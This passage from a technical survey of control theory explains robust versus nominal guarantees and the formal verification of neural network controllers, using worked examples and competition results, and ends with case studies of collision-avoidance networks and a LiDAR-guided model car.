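A certificate supports only the claim that the risk was below α at some earlier step. In an example with simulated share prices, the method certified one margin on day 725, and the margin's risk later rose above α again. To use a certificate for control, the designer must know how much the risk can rise as the state, the input and the disturbances change. The controller uses a certified margin only while α plus the largest possible rise stays within a second limit, α₀. Otherwise it returns to the safe margin. Trakas and colleagues prove that, with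 a chosen confidence, the risk stays within α₀ at every step under this rule.

They simulated a robot in a maze with α₀ = 30% and a confidence of 80%, among other settings.

| Choice of margin | Average size relative to the safe margin | Mission time (s) | Barrier condition violated (%) | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 48.7 | 24.9 | not given |
| Quantile tracking, an online conformal method | 0.50 | 51.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
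| Certified, detailed bounds on the rise in risk | 0.52 | 51.3 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Certified, general bounds on the rise in risk | 0.97 | 54.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Safe margin throughout | 1.00 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 0 |

Quantile tracking was about as fast as certification with detailed bounds, but only certification kept the risk within its limit in every run. The certified margins could be small because the designers used the known shapes of the obstacles to calculate how much the risk could rise. With more general bounds, the controller could rarely rely on a certificate and kept nearly the full safe margin.

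A limit of 30% at each step is weak. Trakas and colleagues also bound the probability that the robot leaves its safe set during a run, and with these settings that bound reaches 100% just five steps after the initial period in which the controller must use the safe margin. A lower limit would require much more data. Certifying a risk below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 test steps without a single excess.

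### The cost of a larger set

A designer who is unsure of the right set could choose a very large one, but performance would suffer. In the maze, the safe margin made the mission 12% longer than no margin. The controller that Dahleh and colleagues designed for a flexing beam was about a thousand times slower than their controller for a rigid one.

A robust controller may be more cautious than necessary because its disturbance set includes disturbances that cannot occur. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses without warning. If the car turns away from an obstacle, reversed steering would turn it towards the obstacle instead. Driving straight past is safe because there is no steering to reverse. But if the disturbance set also includes turns that the car cannot make,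 driving straight appears unsafe too.

Seo and Bajcsy work with *world models*, neural networks that learn from camera images to predict the results of a robot's actions. The internal states of such a network have no clear physical meaning, so an expert cannot specify a disturbance in newtons. Their disturbance set contains predictions within a certain distance of the network's own, and they calibrate that distance by conformal prediction. They also exclude states unlike the training data, which makes the resulting safety filter less conservative but may exclude real disturbances that the data lacked. On a real robot arm, a filter of this kind reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

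If the set is too large, there may be no controller that works for all of it. Suppose an installer may have swapped heating and cooling in the house, so the strength k is either 1 or −1. No linear controller is stable in both cases. A controller that tries a correction and observes the result can handle either case, but such learning also has limits.

Guo gives such a limit for the plant x⁺ = f(x) + u + w, where w is bounded and f is unknown. The size of the set of possible f is measured by L, the greatest slope f can have over long distances. If L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, one feedback law keeps the state bounded for every f in the set. This law estimates f at the present state from its value at the nearest state visited before, and steers the state toward the middle of the range visited so far. If L equals or exceeds this limit, no feedback law can keep the state bounded for every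 f in the set, however it uses its measurements.

*A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) extends this result to plants with several coupled states. The limit is below 1.141 for 100 states and below 1.02 for 1,000, and it approaches 1 as the number of states grows. If the slope is below 1, the state stays bounded without any control, so feedback adds very little for a large plant when the designer knows only its slope. Controllers for large plants depend on more detailed knowledge, which makes the disturbance set smaller.

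### Whether the distinction collapses

Formally, a robust guarantee is a nominal guarantee for a different model, and a nominal guarantee is the case in which the disturbance set contains only zero. In the heated house, the guarantee for |w| ≤ 0.1 concerns a model in which the next state can be anything between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1. It applies exactly when the real house behaves as this model allows. A larger disturbance set gives another model, whose guarantee has the same kind of condition with a different boundary.

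It still matters whether the set contains anything besides zero, because no real house follows x⁺ = 0.5x exactly. The nominal guarantee's condition therefore fails from the first hour, whereas |w| ≤ 0.1 may hold for years.

Engineers can also calculate how far a guarantee extends, and they often measure it on the real system, for example by raising the gain until the loop begins to oscillate. Doyle's LQG controller becomes unstable when the gain rises by 5.6%, while an LQR controller with full measurement tolerates any increase. Both have valid nominal proofs, so the critic would need the margins to tell them apart. But margins do not rank all controllers in one order, because one controller may tolerate a larger gain error and another a longer delay.

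The disturbance bound can also serve as an alarm threshold. In the house, w = x⁺ − x − u, so the thermostat can calculate the disturbance every hour and warn when it approaches 0.1. The alarm detects an excess only after it occurs, so the system also needs a safe response, like the safe margin in the maze.

Monitoring also depends on the sensors. Suppose the thermometer reads three degrees too high. The controller brings the *reading* to the target, so the house settles three degrees too cold, outside the band of 0.25. Because every reading is wrong by the same amount, the error cancels out when the thermostat calculates w, and the result is w = 0.

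Data can change what the last assumption is about, but cannot remove it. Cherenson and Panagou replace a bound on the disturbance with a bound on its rate of change, and Trakas and colleagues assume a safe margin and a limit on how fast the risk can rise. These assumptions may be easier to justify, but they still have to be justified from outside the proof.

The critic also assumes that we can know nothing about how a system behaves under disturbances outside the set, but input-to-state results show that we sometimes can. The trolley's robust rule allows for disturbances up to 0.2, and at 0.3 the trolley passes the line by only 0.05. In Teel's example, by contrast, even an arbitrarily small sensor error can keep the state away from the target forever.

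But input-to-state results also have limits. The proof in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* covers only disturbances within the assumed set, because a larger one could leave the controller without a plan that satisfies its constraints. The bound for the trolley's nominal rule, x ≤ 1 + |d|/2, holds for disturbances of every size, but it is useful only if something else limits d. For example, if position measurements arrive late, the difference between the trolley's speed and the speed the rule would command with current measurements counts as d. If the delay exceeds about 0.79 seconds, the trolley swings back and forth across the line, further each time. Because d grows with the swings, the bound remains true but no longer limits how far the trolley goes.

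## How neural network controllers are formally verified

Most of the controllers so far had a formula short enough to analyse by hand, but engineers increasingly use neural networks as controllers because a network can learn from examples or trial and error and takes little time to run. A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common function is ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The neurons form layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next.

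Two neurons can reproduce the controller of the heated house:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, ReLU(−x) is zero and u = −0.5x. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and u again equals −0.5x. The closed loop is therefore still x⁺ = 0.5x + w.

Each ReLU in a network is either active or zero, and each combination of these states has its own linear formula. A network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations, which is too many to check one by one. Verification programs avoid listing them all by calculating ranges that are certain to contain the network's output.

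### The network alone and the closed loop

An *open-loop* property concerns only the network and has the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the outputs lie in that range". For example, inputs between −1 and 1 give the house's network outputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Proving this requires no model of the house, but it establishes little about how the house behaves. A network with both signs reversed has the same output range, but its closed loop is x⁺ = 1.5x + w, so the temperature diverges.

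Most tests in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, are open-loop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes many that check whether an image classifier gives the same answer when the pixels change slightly.

A *closed-loop* property, such as "the state never leaves [−1, 1]", depends on both the network and the plant, so proving it requires a model of the plant. One step of the closed loop is a function that maps the current state and disturbance to the next state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check such functions with α,β-CROWN, the program that won VNN-COMP 2026. The user writes the plant's equations, the network and the property as one chain of elementary operations, and the program bounds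 the whole chain, so a question about one step of the closed loop becomes an open-loop question about a larger function.

### A proof by hand

To prove that the house never leaves [−1, 1], it is enough to show that every state in this range leads to a next state that is also in the range. *Interval bound propagation* calculates a range for each quantity in turn. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With w = 0, the next state x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This bound is correct, but it is too wide to prove that the next state stays within [−1, 1].

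The range is too wide because the calculation adds the largest x to the largest u, which never occur together. At x = 1, the network outputs −0.5.

Splitting the range at 0 reduces this error enough to prove safety. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero, so u lies between −0.5 and 0, and the next state lies between −0.5 and 1. By symmetry, states between −1 and 0 lead to states between −1 and 0.5. Both results lie within [−1, 1], so if the house's state starts in that range, it stays there when there is no disturbance.

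Adding a disturbance |w| ≤ 0.2 raises the upper bound for x between 0 and 1 to 1.2, so the proof fails again, although the true next state is never above 0.7. Halving the pieces once more would be enough. For x between 0.5 and 1, u is at most −0.25, so the next state is at most 1 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.95.

Linear bounds complete the proof without any splitting. They enclose each neuron between two straight lines, which preserves part of the relationship between u and x. For z between −1 and 1,

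az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5,

where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. In the formula for the next state, ReLU(x) has a negative weight, so its lower line gives an upper bound. ReLU(−x) has a positive weight, so its upper line does. Together they give

x⁺ ≤ x − 0.5ax + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5) + w = (0.75 − 0.5a)x + 0.25 + w.

With a = 1, the right-hand side is 0.25x + 0.25 + w, which is at most 0.7. By symmetry, the next state is at least −0.7, so the house's state always stays in [−1, 1]. With a = 0, the bound is 1.2, which exceeds 1, so the proof fails. The proof works for any slope a of at least 0.4.

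### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

α,β-CROWN carries out the same steps for networks with many layers. It starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, until the bound depends only on the inputs. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, which the program finds by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. If that range does not include zero, the ReLU is already a straight line and the replacement loses nothing. The program has similar linear bounds for multiplication, sines and other operations that occur in a plant's equations. Li and colleagues note that one backward pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient when training the network.

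The α in the program's name refers to the slopes, which the program adjusts to tighten the bound. If the bound is still inconclusive, the program uses *branch-and-bound*. It divides the region in two, bounds each part, discards the parts it has a proof for and divides the rest again. It can cut the longest side of a part or the side that most affects the bound. It can also divide the problem according to whether a particular neuron is active, and the β refers to its method for using that information. In the house example, cutting at x = 0 divides the region and also separates the cases where a neuron is active from those where it is inactive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

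The program usually looks for a counterexample before attempting a proof. It takes many trial states and moves each one in the direction that brings it closest to violating the property. A run ends when the program proves the property, finds a state that violates it, or runs out of time. Running out of time is weak evidence of danger. For example, with a single cut, interval bounds could not prove that the disturbed house stays in [−1, 1], although its state never comes within 0.3 of the limit after the first step.

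A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true of the mathematical object it was given. Loose bounds still enclose the true values, so the verifier remains sound, but it more often fails to prove properties that are true.

### Reachable sets

A *reachable set* contains every state that the closed loop can reach at a given time from a set of starting states. Verification tools usually compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it, then use that larger set as the starting set for the next step, and repeat. If none of the computed sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the period they cover.

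For the house with |w| ≤ 0.2 and starting states up to 1 in size, the linear bounds with a = 1 give sets of size 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 after the first three steps, and the sizes approach 0.4 as the steps continue. Interval bounds without splitting give 1.7, 2.75 and 4.3 after the same steps, and about 80 after ten. Each step's error enlarges the starting set for the next, so the calculated set keeps growing even though every real trajectory stays within 1.

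Research tools have the same difficulty. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the tests with neural network controllers in ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop verification. In one test, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulations looked stable, but the reachable set calculated by the tool CORA grew explosively, and no tool has yet solved the problem.

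Proofs by reachable sets usually cover a limited time. For example, all four tools in the comparison proved that a car with a neural network cruise controller keeps a safe distance for the first five seconds after the vehicle ahead brakes. A proof covers all later time only if some calculated set lies inside an earlier one, as the house's set of size 0.7 lies inside [−1, 1].

### Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions

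A Lyapunov or barrier function gives a proof that covers unlimited time, but these functions are hard to find for complicated plants. Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as the function, often together with the controller. The trained function is called a *certificate*, and others can check it without trusting the training that produced it.

Li and colleagues put the Lyapunov check in a form that a verifier can handle. The designer chooses a box around the target, a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, a level c, and a fraction κ between 0 and 1. Every state x in the box must satisfy at least one of two conditions:

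- V(x) ≥ c.
- The next state is also in the box, and its V is at most (1 − κ)V(x).

A trajectory that starts in the box with V below c then stays there forever, and V falls by at least the fraction κ at every step. Verifiers work on boxes, but the region where V is below c is usually curved, so the condition V(x) ≥ c exempts the corners of the box, where V might not decrease.

Close to the target, the Lyapunov function V and its decrease both approach zero, so a verifier cannot reliably distinguish them from zero. Designers therefore allow a small tolerance or exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the check. In continuous time, the proof then shows that the state enters this neighbourhood and stays there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the target.

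For a barrier function h, the verifier must bound the rate of change dh/dt, which depends on the gradient of h. If h is a neural network, α,β-CROWN adds the gradient calculation to the chain of operations and bounds it the same way as the other operations.

Early training methods searched for states that violated the conditions, added them to the training data and retrained. The resulting functions could be valid but hard to verify. *Certified training* instead uses the verifier's bounds as the training objective. Li and colleagues report that certified training made a network for a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions five times faster to verify.

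### Disturbances as extra inputs

To prove a robust property, the verifier treats the disturbance as another input. In the house example, it bounds the next state over every state x with |x| ≤ 1 and every disturbance w with |w| ≤ 0.2. The proof therefore covers every sequence of disturbances within this bound, including one that an opponent chooses step by step.

In the Lyapunov check, Li and colleagues add a term ψ(w) for the disturbance, as in the condition for input-to-state stability:

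V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

The state cannot leave the region where V ≤ c if ψ(w) never exceeds ν, ν ≤ κc, and the next state always stays in the box. For the house, take V = x². Since (0.5x + w)² is at most 0.5x² + 2w², the inequality holds with κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w². For |w| ≤ 0.2 this gives ν = 0.08, so c must be at least 0.16. Every band of ±0.4 or wider is therefore safe, and no narrower band is safe for this disturbance set.

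A larger disturbance set makes the proof take longer. With interval bounds and repeated halving, proving that the house stays in [−1, 1] takes 2 pieces without disturbance, 4 for |w| ≤ 0.2 and 14 for |w| ≤ 0.49. The property still holds for |w| ≤ 0.5, but no finite number of pieces proves it with these bounds. Each independent disturbance also adds a dimension to the box, and halving every input once creates 4,096 pieces with 12 inputs and 32,768 with 15.

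Accounting for disturbances can also shrink the certified region. For example, suppose an unstable plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u + w has its input u limited to the range from −1 to 1. Without disturbance, a controller can hold the state within |x| ≤ 2. With |w| ≤ 0.2, it can guarantee only |x| ≤ 1.6, however good the verifier is, because the disturbance can make the state diverge from any point further out.

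Some tools reduce computing time by replacing the disturbance set with a single assumption. In the ARCH-COMP test VerticalCAS, a set of networks advises a pilot to climb or descend, and most advice leaves the pilot a choice of accelerations. The aircraft must avoid a near-collision whatever the pilot chooses. Some tools cannot follow all the choices efficiently, so the rules let them assume that the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For one of the four starting climb rates, CORA and another tool, CROWN-Reach, proved safety under the first assumption and found a violation under the second, so the nominal claim was true but the robust claim was false for the same networks and equations.

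### Errors in what the controller measures

Sensor error is another input. If the thermometer is wrong by e, the network receives x + e instead of x. With |e| ≤ 0.1 and |w| ≤ 0.2, the linear bounds give an upper limit of 0.8 on the next state, while its true maximum is 0.75. The state still provably stays in [−1, 1].

Many controllers act on an estimate of the state. The designer can treat the estimation error as e, but then needs a bound on it that holds in operation. In Doyle's counterexample, a wrong actuator gain made every command add to the estimation error, so a bound calculated from the exact model would have been wrong. The designer can instead include the estimator in the model, so that the verifier calculates the error, but an estimator that tracks every state doubles the number of state variables.

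Controllers that use cameras are harder to verify because nobody can write down an equation that turns an aircraft's position into an image. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. In the benchmark, a second network generates the camera image and feeds it to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, which are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. These two numbers range from −0.8 to 0.8 and act as the disturbance set. A proof covers every image that the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce others.

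### Training a controller for a larger certified region

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller and its certificate together to make the region they can certify under disturbance as large as possible. During training, the method samples states and disturbances and moves them towards the worst violation it can find. It keeps the worst cases and penalises the networks for them. Another penalty term encourages a larger region. When the search finds no more violations, the method enlarges the box and continues. After training, α,β-CROWN checks candidate regions of different sizes to find the largest it can verify.

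The test plant was a simulated pendulum that a motor balances upright. In one experiment, an outside torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit disturbed the pendulum. In the other, the torque on the pendulum could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The verifier represents this error as one extra input between −1 and 1, multiplied by a quarter of the commanded torque. The error can change from moment to moment, but this model does not cover delayed commands, because it allows no error when the present command is zero, and the old command can still be large then.

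The baseline replaces each nonlinear part of the loop with a quadratic bound and solves the resulting matrix inequalities. The table gives the area of the certified region, in radians times radians per second, and the total computing time.

| Method | Outside torque: area | Time (min) | Uncertain motor: area | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and certificate | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
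| Certificate retrained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Controller and certificate retrained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The largest region is 78 times as large as the baseline, but most of the gain came from the verifier. Checking the original controller and certificate with α,β-CROWN made the region 51 times as large, and training enlarged it by a further factor of 1.5. In the experiment with the uncertain motor, the region grew by a factor of 10 in total. The runs with α,β-CROWN took roughly 300 to 4,000 times as long as the matrix method, though they all finished within two hours. Neither experiment includes a run without disturbance, so the results do not show how much longer the robust guarantee took to verify than a nominal one would, or how much smaller its region is.

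In the experiment with outside torque, the certificate guarantees that the state never leaves the region and that the sum of its squared deviations is at most 10,000 times the sum of the squared torques, plus a term that depends on the starting state. The guarantee about the region is more useful. Under a constant torque at the assumed limit of 0.075 newton-metres, the bound on the deviations would allow an average deviation of 7.5, but the pendulum already hangs straight down at 3.1 radians.

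For the retrained controller and certificate, counterexamples ruled out any region larger than 13.1, so no verifier could have certified more than that. The certified region was 12.5, so loose bounds reduced it by at most about 5%.

### Networks that imitate a robust controller

A designer can also start from a controller that already has a robust proof and train a network to imitate it. If the proof tolerates command errors of up to ε, and the network's commands always stay within ε of the original ones, the guarantee also holds for the network. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) applies this idea to model predictive control, which otherwise has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

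Their argument has to cover the states between the training examples. Suppose that the network's error is at most ε₀ at every example, and that the commands of the original controller and the network change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. At a distance δ from an example, the error is then at most ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)δ. It stays within ε if every state has an example within

δ = (ε − ε₀)/(L₁ + L₂).

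For a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, the permitted error ε was set to 0.05, a tenth of the input's range, and ε₀ to 0.01. With L₁ = 3.15 and L₂ = 3.5, the distance δ is about 0.006. Covering the region at this spacing took 6.4 million examples, each of which required solving the original optimisation problem. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per command on average, compared with 20.7 milliseconds for the original controller. Its largest error over 100 test runs was 0.0009, far below the permitted error.

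"Certified" is too strong a word for this proof, because L₁ is estimated from 10,000 sampled states. If the original controller's commands change faster than this estimate somewhere between the samples, the error bound may not hold there. A model predictive controller's commands can even jump, as in Teel's example. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore also require the nearby example to lie in the same smooth part of the control law, which close spacing alone does not ensure. L₂, the bound on the network's own rate of change, does not rely on sampling because it is derived from the network's weights.

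The number of examples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a plant with eight variables instead of four would need roughly 4 × 10¹³ examples at the same spacing. Allowing for the network's errors also narrows the limits within which the original controller can plan. In a second case, a drone that moves vertically, the permitted ranges of height and speed at the end of each plan shrink by about 31% and 37%.

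### The size of system that tools can handle

The open-loop tests are much larger than the closed-loop ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of tests. In 2026 there were 11 teams and 30 sets. The largest network in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The networks in the two sets on control certificates had between 275 and about 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

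The image tests involve small changes to one picture, whereas a control certificate must hold throughout a region of states. Because the two kinds of test differ in difficulty as well as size, parameter counts alone are a poor guide to what a tool can prove.

In ARCH-COMP 2026, no controller had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The table shows how many seconds three tools took on some of the tests. It omits the fourth tool, immrax, because immrax assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, whereas in the official tests the command stays fixed between updates.

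| Test | Period covered (s) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle with a small disturbance | 10 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 5 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | no proof | no result | no proof |

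The training method had a large effect on verification time. For the robot's robust controller, the designers trained the network on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, and CORA then verified it in about 2 seconds instead of nearly 7 minutes. The choice of tool mattered as much. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, while CORA took half a minute. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

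Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 plants in 2025 and 2026, and the tools proved essentially the same properties in both years. The main progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. Only the unicycle test includes a disturbance from an outside force or model error, and that disturbance is at most 0.0001. The results therefore show much more about nominal verification than about robust verification.

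A verifier is a program and can have errors. The VNN-COMP competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Another entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds because an extensive search found no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, so they are not proofs.

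### What a finished certificate covers

The certificate for the house covers the two-neuron network and the model x⁺ = x + u + w, for starting states with |x| ≤ 1 and disturbances with |w| ≤ 0.2. It guarantees that the state stays in [−1, 1] forever, if the arithmetic is exact. Certificates for larger systems also depend on the network, the model, the starting states, the disturbance bound, the property being proved and the arithmetic.

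| Item | House | Example from the competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two neurons with fixed weights | In one test the command is the network's output minus 10, and the proof covers only this combination |
| Model | x⁺ = x + u + w | In one set of tests a small network stands in for a quadrotor's equations |
| Region | \|x\| ≤ 1 | The ARCH-COMP quadrotor starts exactly level and without rotating |
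| Disturbance set | \|w\| ≤ 0.2, free to change at every step | JuliaReach treats the unicycle's disturbance as an unknown constant |
| Time horizon | Unlimited | Five seconds for cruise control |
| Arithmetic | Exact | Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round |

When a neural network replaces the plant's equations in a proof, the result applies to the real equations only if the disturbance set also includes the network's approximation error. A proof for a constant disturbance does not cover gusts that change direction.

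The model includes the controller's timing. One ARCH-COMP test requires a pendulum to be within a certain angle of upright after half a second and to stay there for another half second. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as updating continuously and found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. Each result is correct for its own model, so an engineer who changed the update rate would need a new proof.

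Rounding matters most when a property holds only narrowly. Until 2025, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it satisfies the input conditions exactly and violates the property when one fixed version of the software runs the network. Ladner and colleagues point out that this makes the scoring repeatable but does not settle borderline cases, since doing the same calculation another way could change the rounding and reverse the result.

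## What proofs about learned controllers have left out

A proof about a learned controller can be correct and still miss a failure that matters in use. Three studies published between 2019 and 2022 found such failures, each with a different cause. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, researchers had mostly proved properties of the neural networks alone, although safety also depends on how the aircraft move. For a small racing car, the proof included the car's motion but assumed that its sensor never fails. For image classifiers, the verifier ignored rounding errors on the computers that run them.

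### Aircraft: a property of the wrong object

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to carry on, or to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). An early prototype looked up its advice in a very large table, which researchers compressed by a factor of about a thousand into 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. The system chooses a network according to its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. The network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

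These networks became a standard test for verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues list ten properties of the networks in VNN-COMP 2025. One requires the system to command a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The ten properties make 186 separate problems, each with a time limit of about two minutes. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished.

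Aircraft can collide even if the networks have this property, because the turn may come too late or the next command may reverse it. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed conditions that favour the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every command exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

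To make the problem finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They then divided the states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart into about 1.27 million pieces, and worked backwards from each. For each piece, they calculated which states could have led to it one second earlier, ran the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and kept those where the networks would have given the necessary command. Repeating this step eventually leaves no earlier states, or it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, the rounded system allows a collision.

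The search usually found a collision within a minute of computing time. When Bak and Tran replayed such cases without rounding, the original networks failed too. In one case, the aircraft using the system was too slow to get out of the way, even though the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system steered it back.

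A third collision involved an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause.

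Bak and Tran could prove safety under narrower conditions. When the controlled aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs was safe for every intruder speed in the operating range. The proof involved checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs, but a designer could make it apply by rounding the inputs in flight. Bak and Tran suggest this as a possible route to certification, usually with a small loss of performance. At speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was unsafe, and a finer search found a collision at 964 feet per second when the original networks were in control.

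A proof that took about a minute showed that the rounded system was also safe when the two aircraft flew at exactly 200 and 185 feet per second. Earlier researchers had proved a simpler collision-avoidance system safe at the same two speeds. A proof for fixed speeds is nominal with respect to speed, and the rounded system was unsafe at many other speeds.

A nominal proof under such favourable assumptions would have been weak evidence of safety in real traffic, but a nominal counterexample is much stronger evidence of danger. Any realistic disturbance set includes the case in which the sensors are accurate and the intruder flies straight, so a robust safety claim for the same range of speeds must also be false.

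Random simulation found these collisions only rarely. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with random starting conditions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 unsafe encounters, or one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. In these few unsafe encounters, the controlled aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search had found the collision at 964 feet per second.

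These rates do not apply to real traffic, because Bak and Tran drew the starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range. An earlier evaluation of the networks also used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. It estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. Evaluators often compare the number of near collisions with and without such a system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions, for example by steering the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

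The study concerns a research prototype, so it is not evidence about collision-avoidance systems in service. Researchers still use similar networks to test certification methods. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), for example, uses two open-source networks, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, which it describes as proofs of concept.

### A racing car: the wrong sensor model

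Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified the closed loop from the start and then tested the same controllers on a physical one-tenth-scale car, which drove through a hallway with right-angled turns. The car measured its distance from the walls with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser rays and times their reflections. A neural network turned these distances into steering commands ten times a second, while the throttle stayed constant.

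The model combined standard equations for the car's motion with the geometry of the hallway, which determined the distance that each ray should measure. The researchers trained the networks in simulation with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. They then used the tool Verisig to check that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to complete one turn.

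A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40. Most of the difficulty came from the plant model, since the network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time. A ray near a corner may hit one wall or another depending on where the car is, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately.

The researchers trained twelve controllers that used 21 rays, and Verisig verified seven of them. It ran out of time on four of the others and crashed on the fifth. Each controller then drove the real car ten times with most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered, and ten times with them exposed. The table groups the controllers by training algorithm and gives the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

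| Controllers | Number | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, TD3 | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified, DDPG | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| **All verified** | **7** | **64 of 70** | **47 of 70** |
| Not verified, TD3 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Not verified, DDPG | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| **All not verified** | **5** | **45 of 50** | **29 of 50** |

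With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the unverified ones in 90%. With the surfaces exposed, these rates fell to 67% and 58%, but the training algorithm made a much larger difference than verification. The six TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the six DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Two verified DDPG controllers were safe in 0 and 2 of 10 runs, fewer than most of the unverified ones.

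These two controllers had been harder to verify. Verisig divides the range of starting positions into small pieces, and it needed 0.2-centimetre pieces for them but 0.5-centimetre pieces for the verified TD3 controllers. Ivanov and colleagues read this as a hint that a controller is sensitive to small changes in its inputs, which is plausible because sensitivity makes the calculated bounds widen quickly. But the evidence is only two controllers, both trained with DDPG, so the algorithm may explain the crashes equally well. Two of the controllers that Verisig could not verify even with the finest pieces were safe in 8 of 10 runs.

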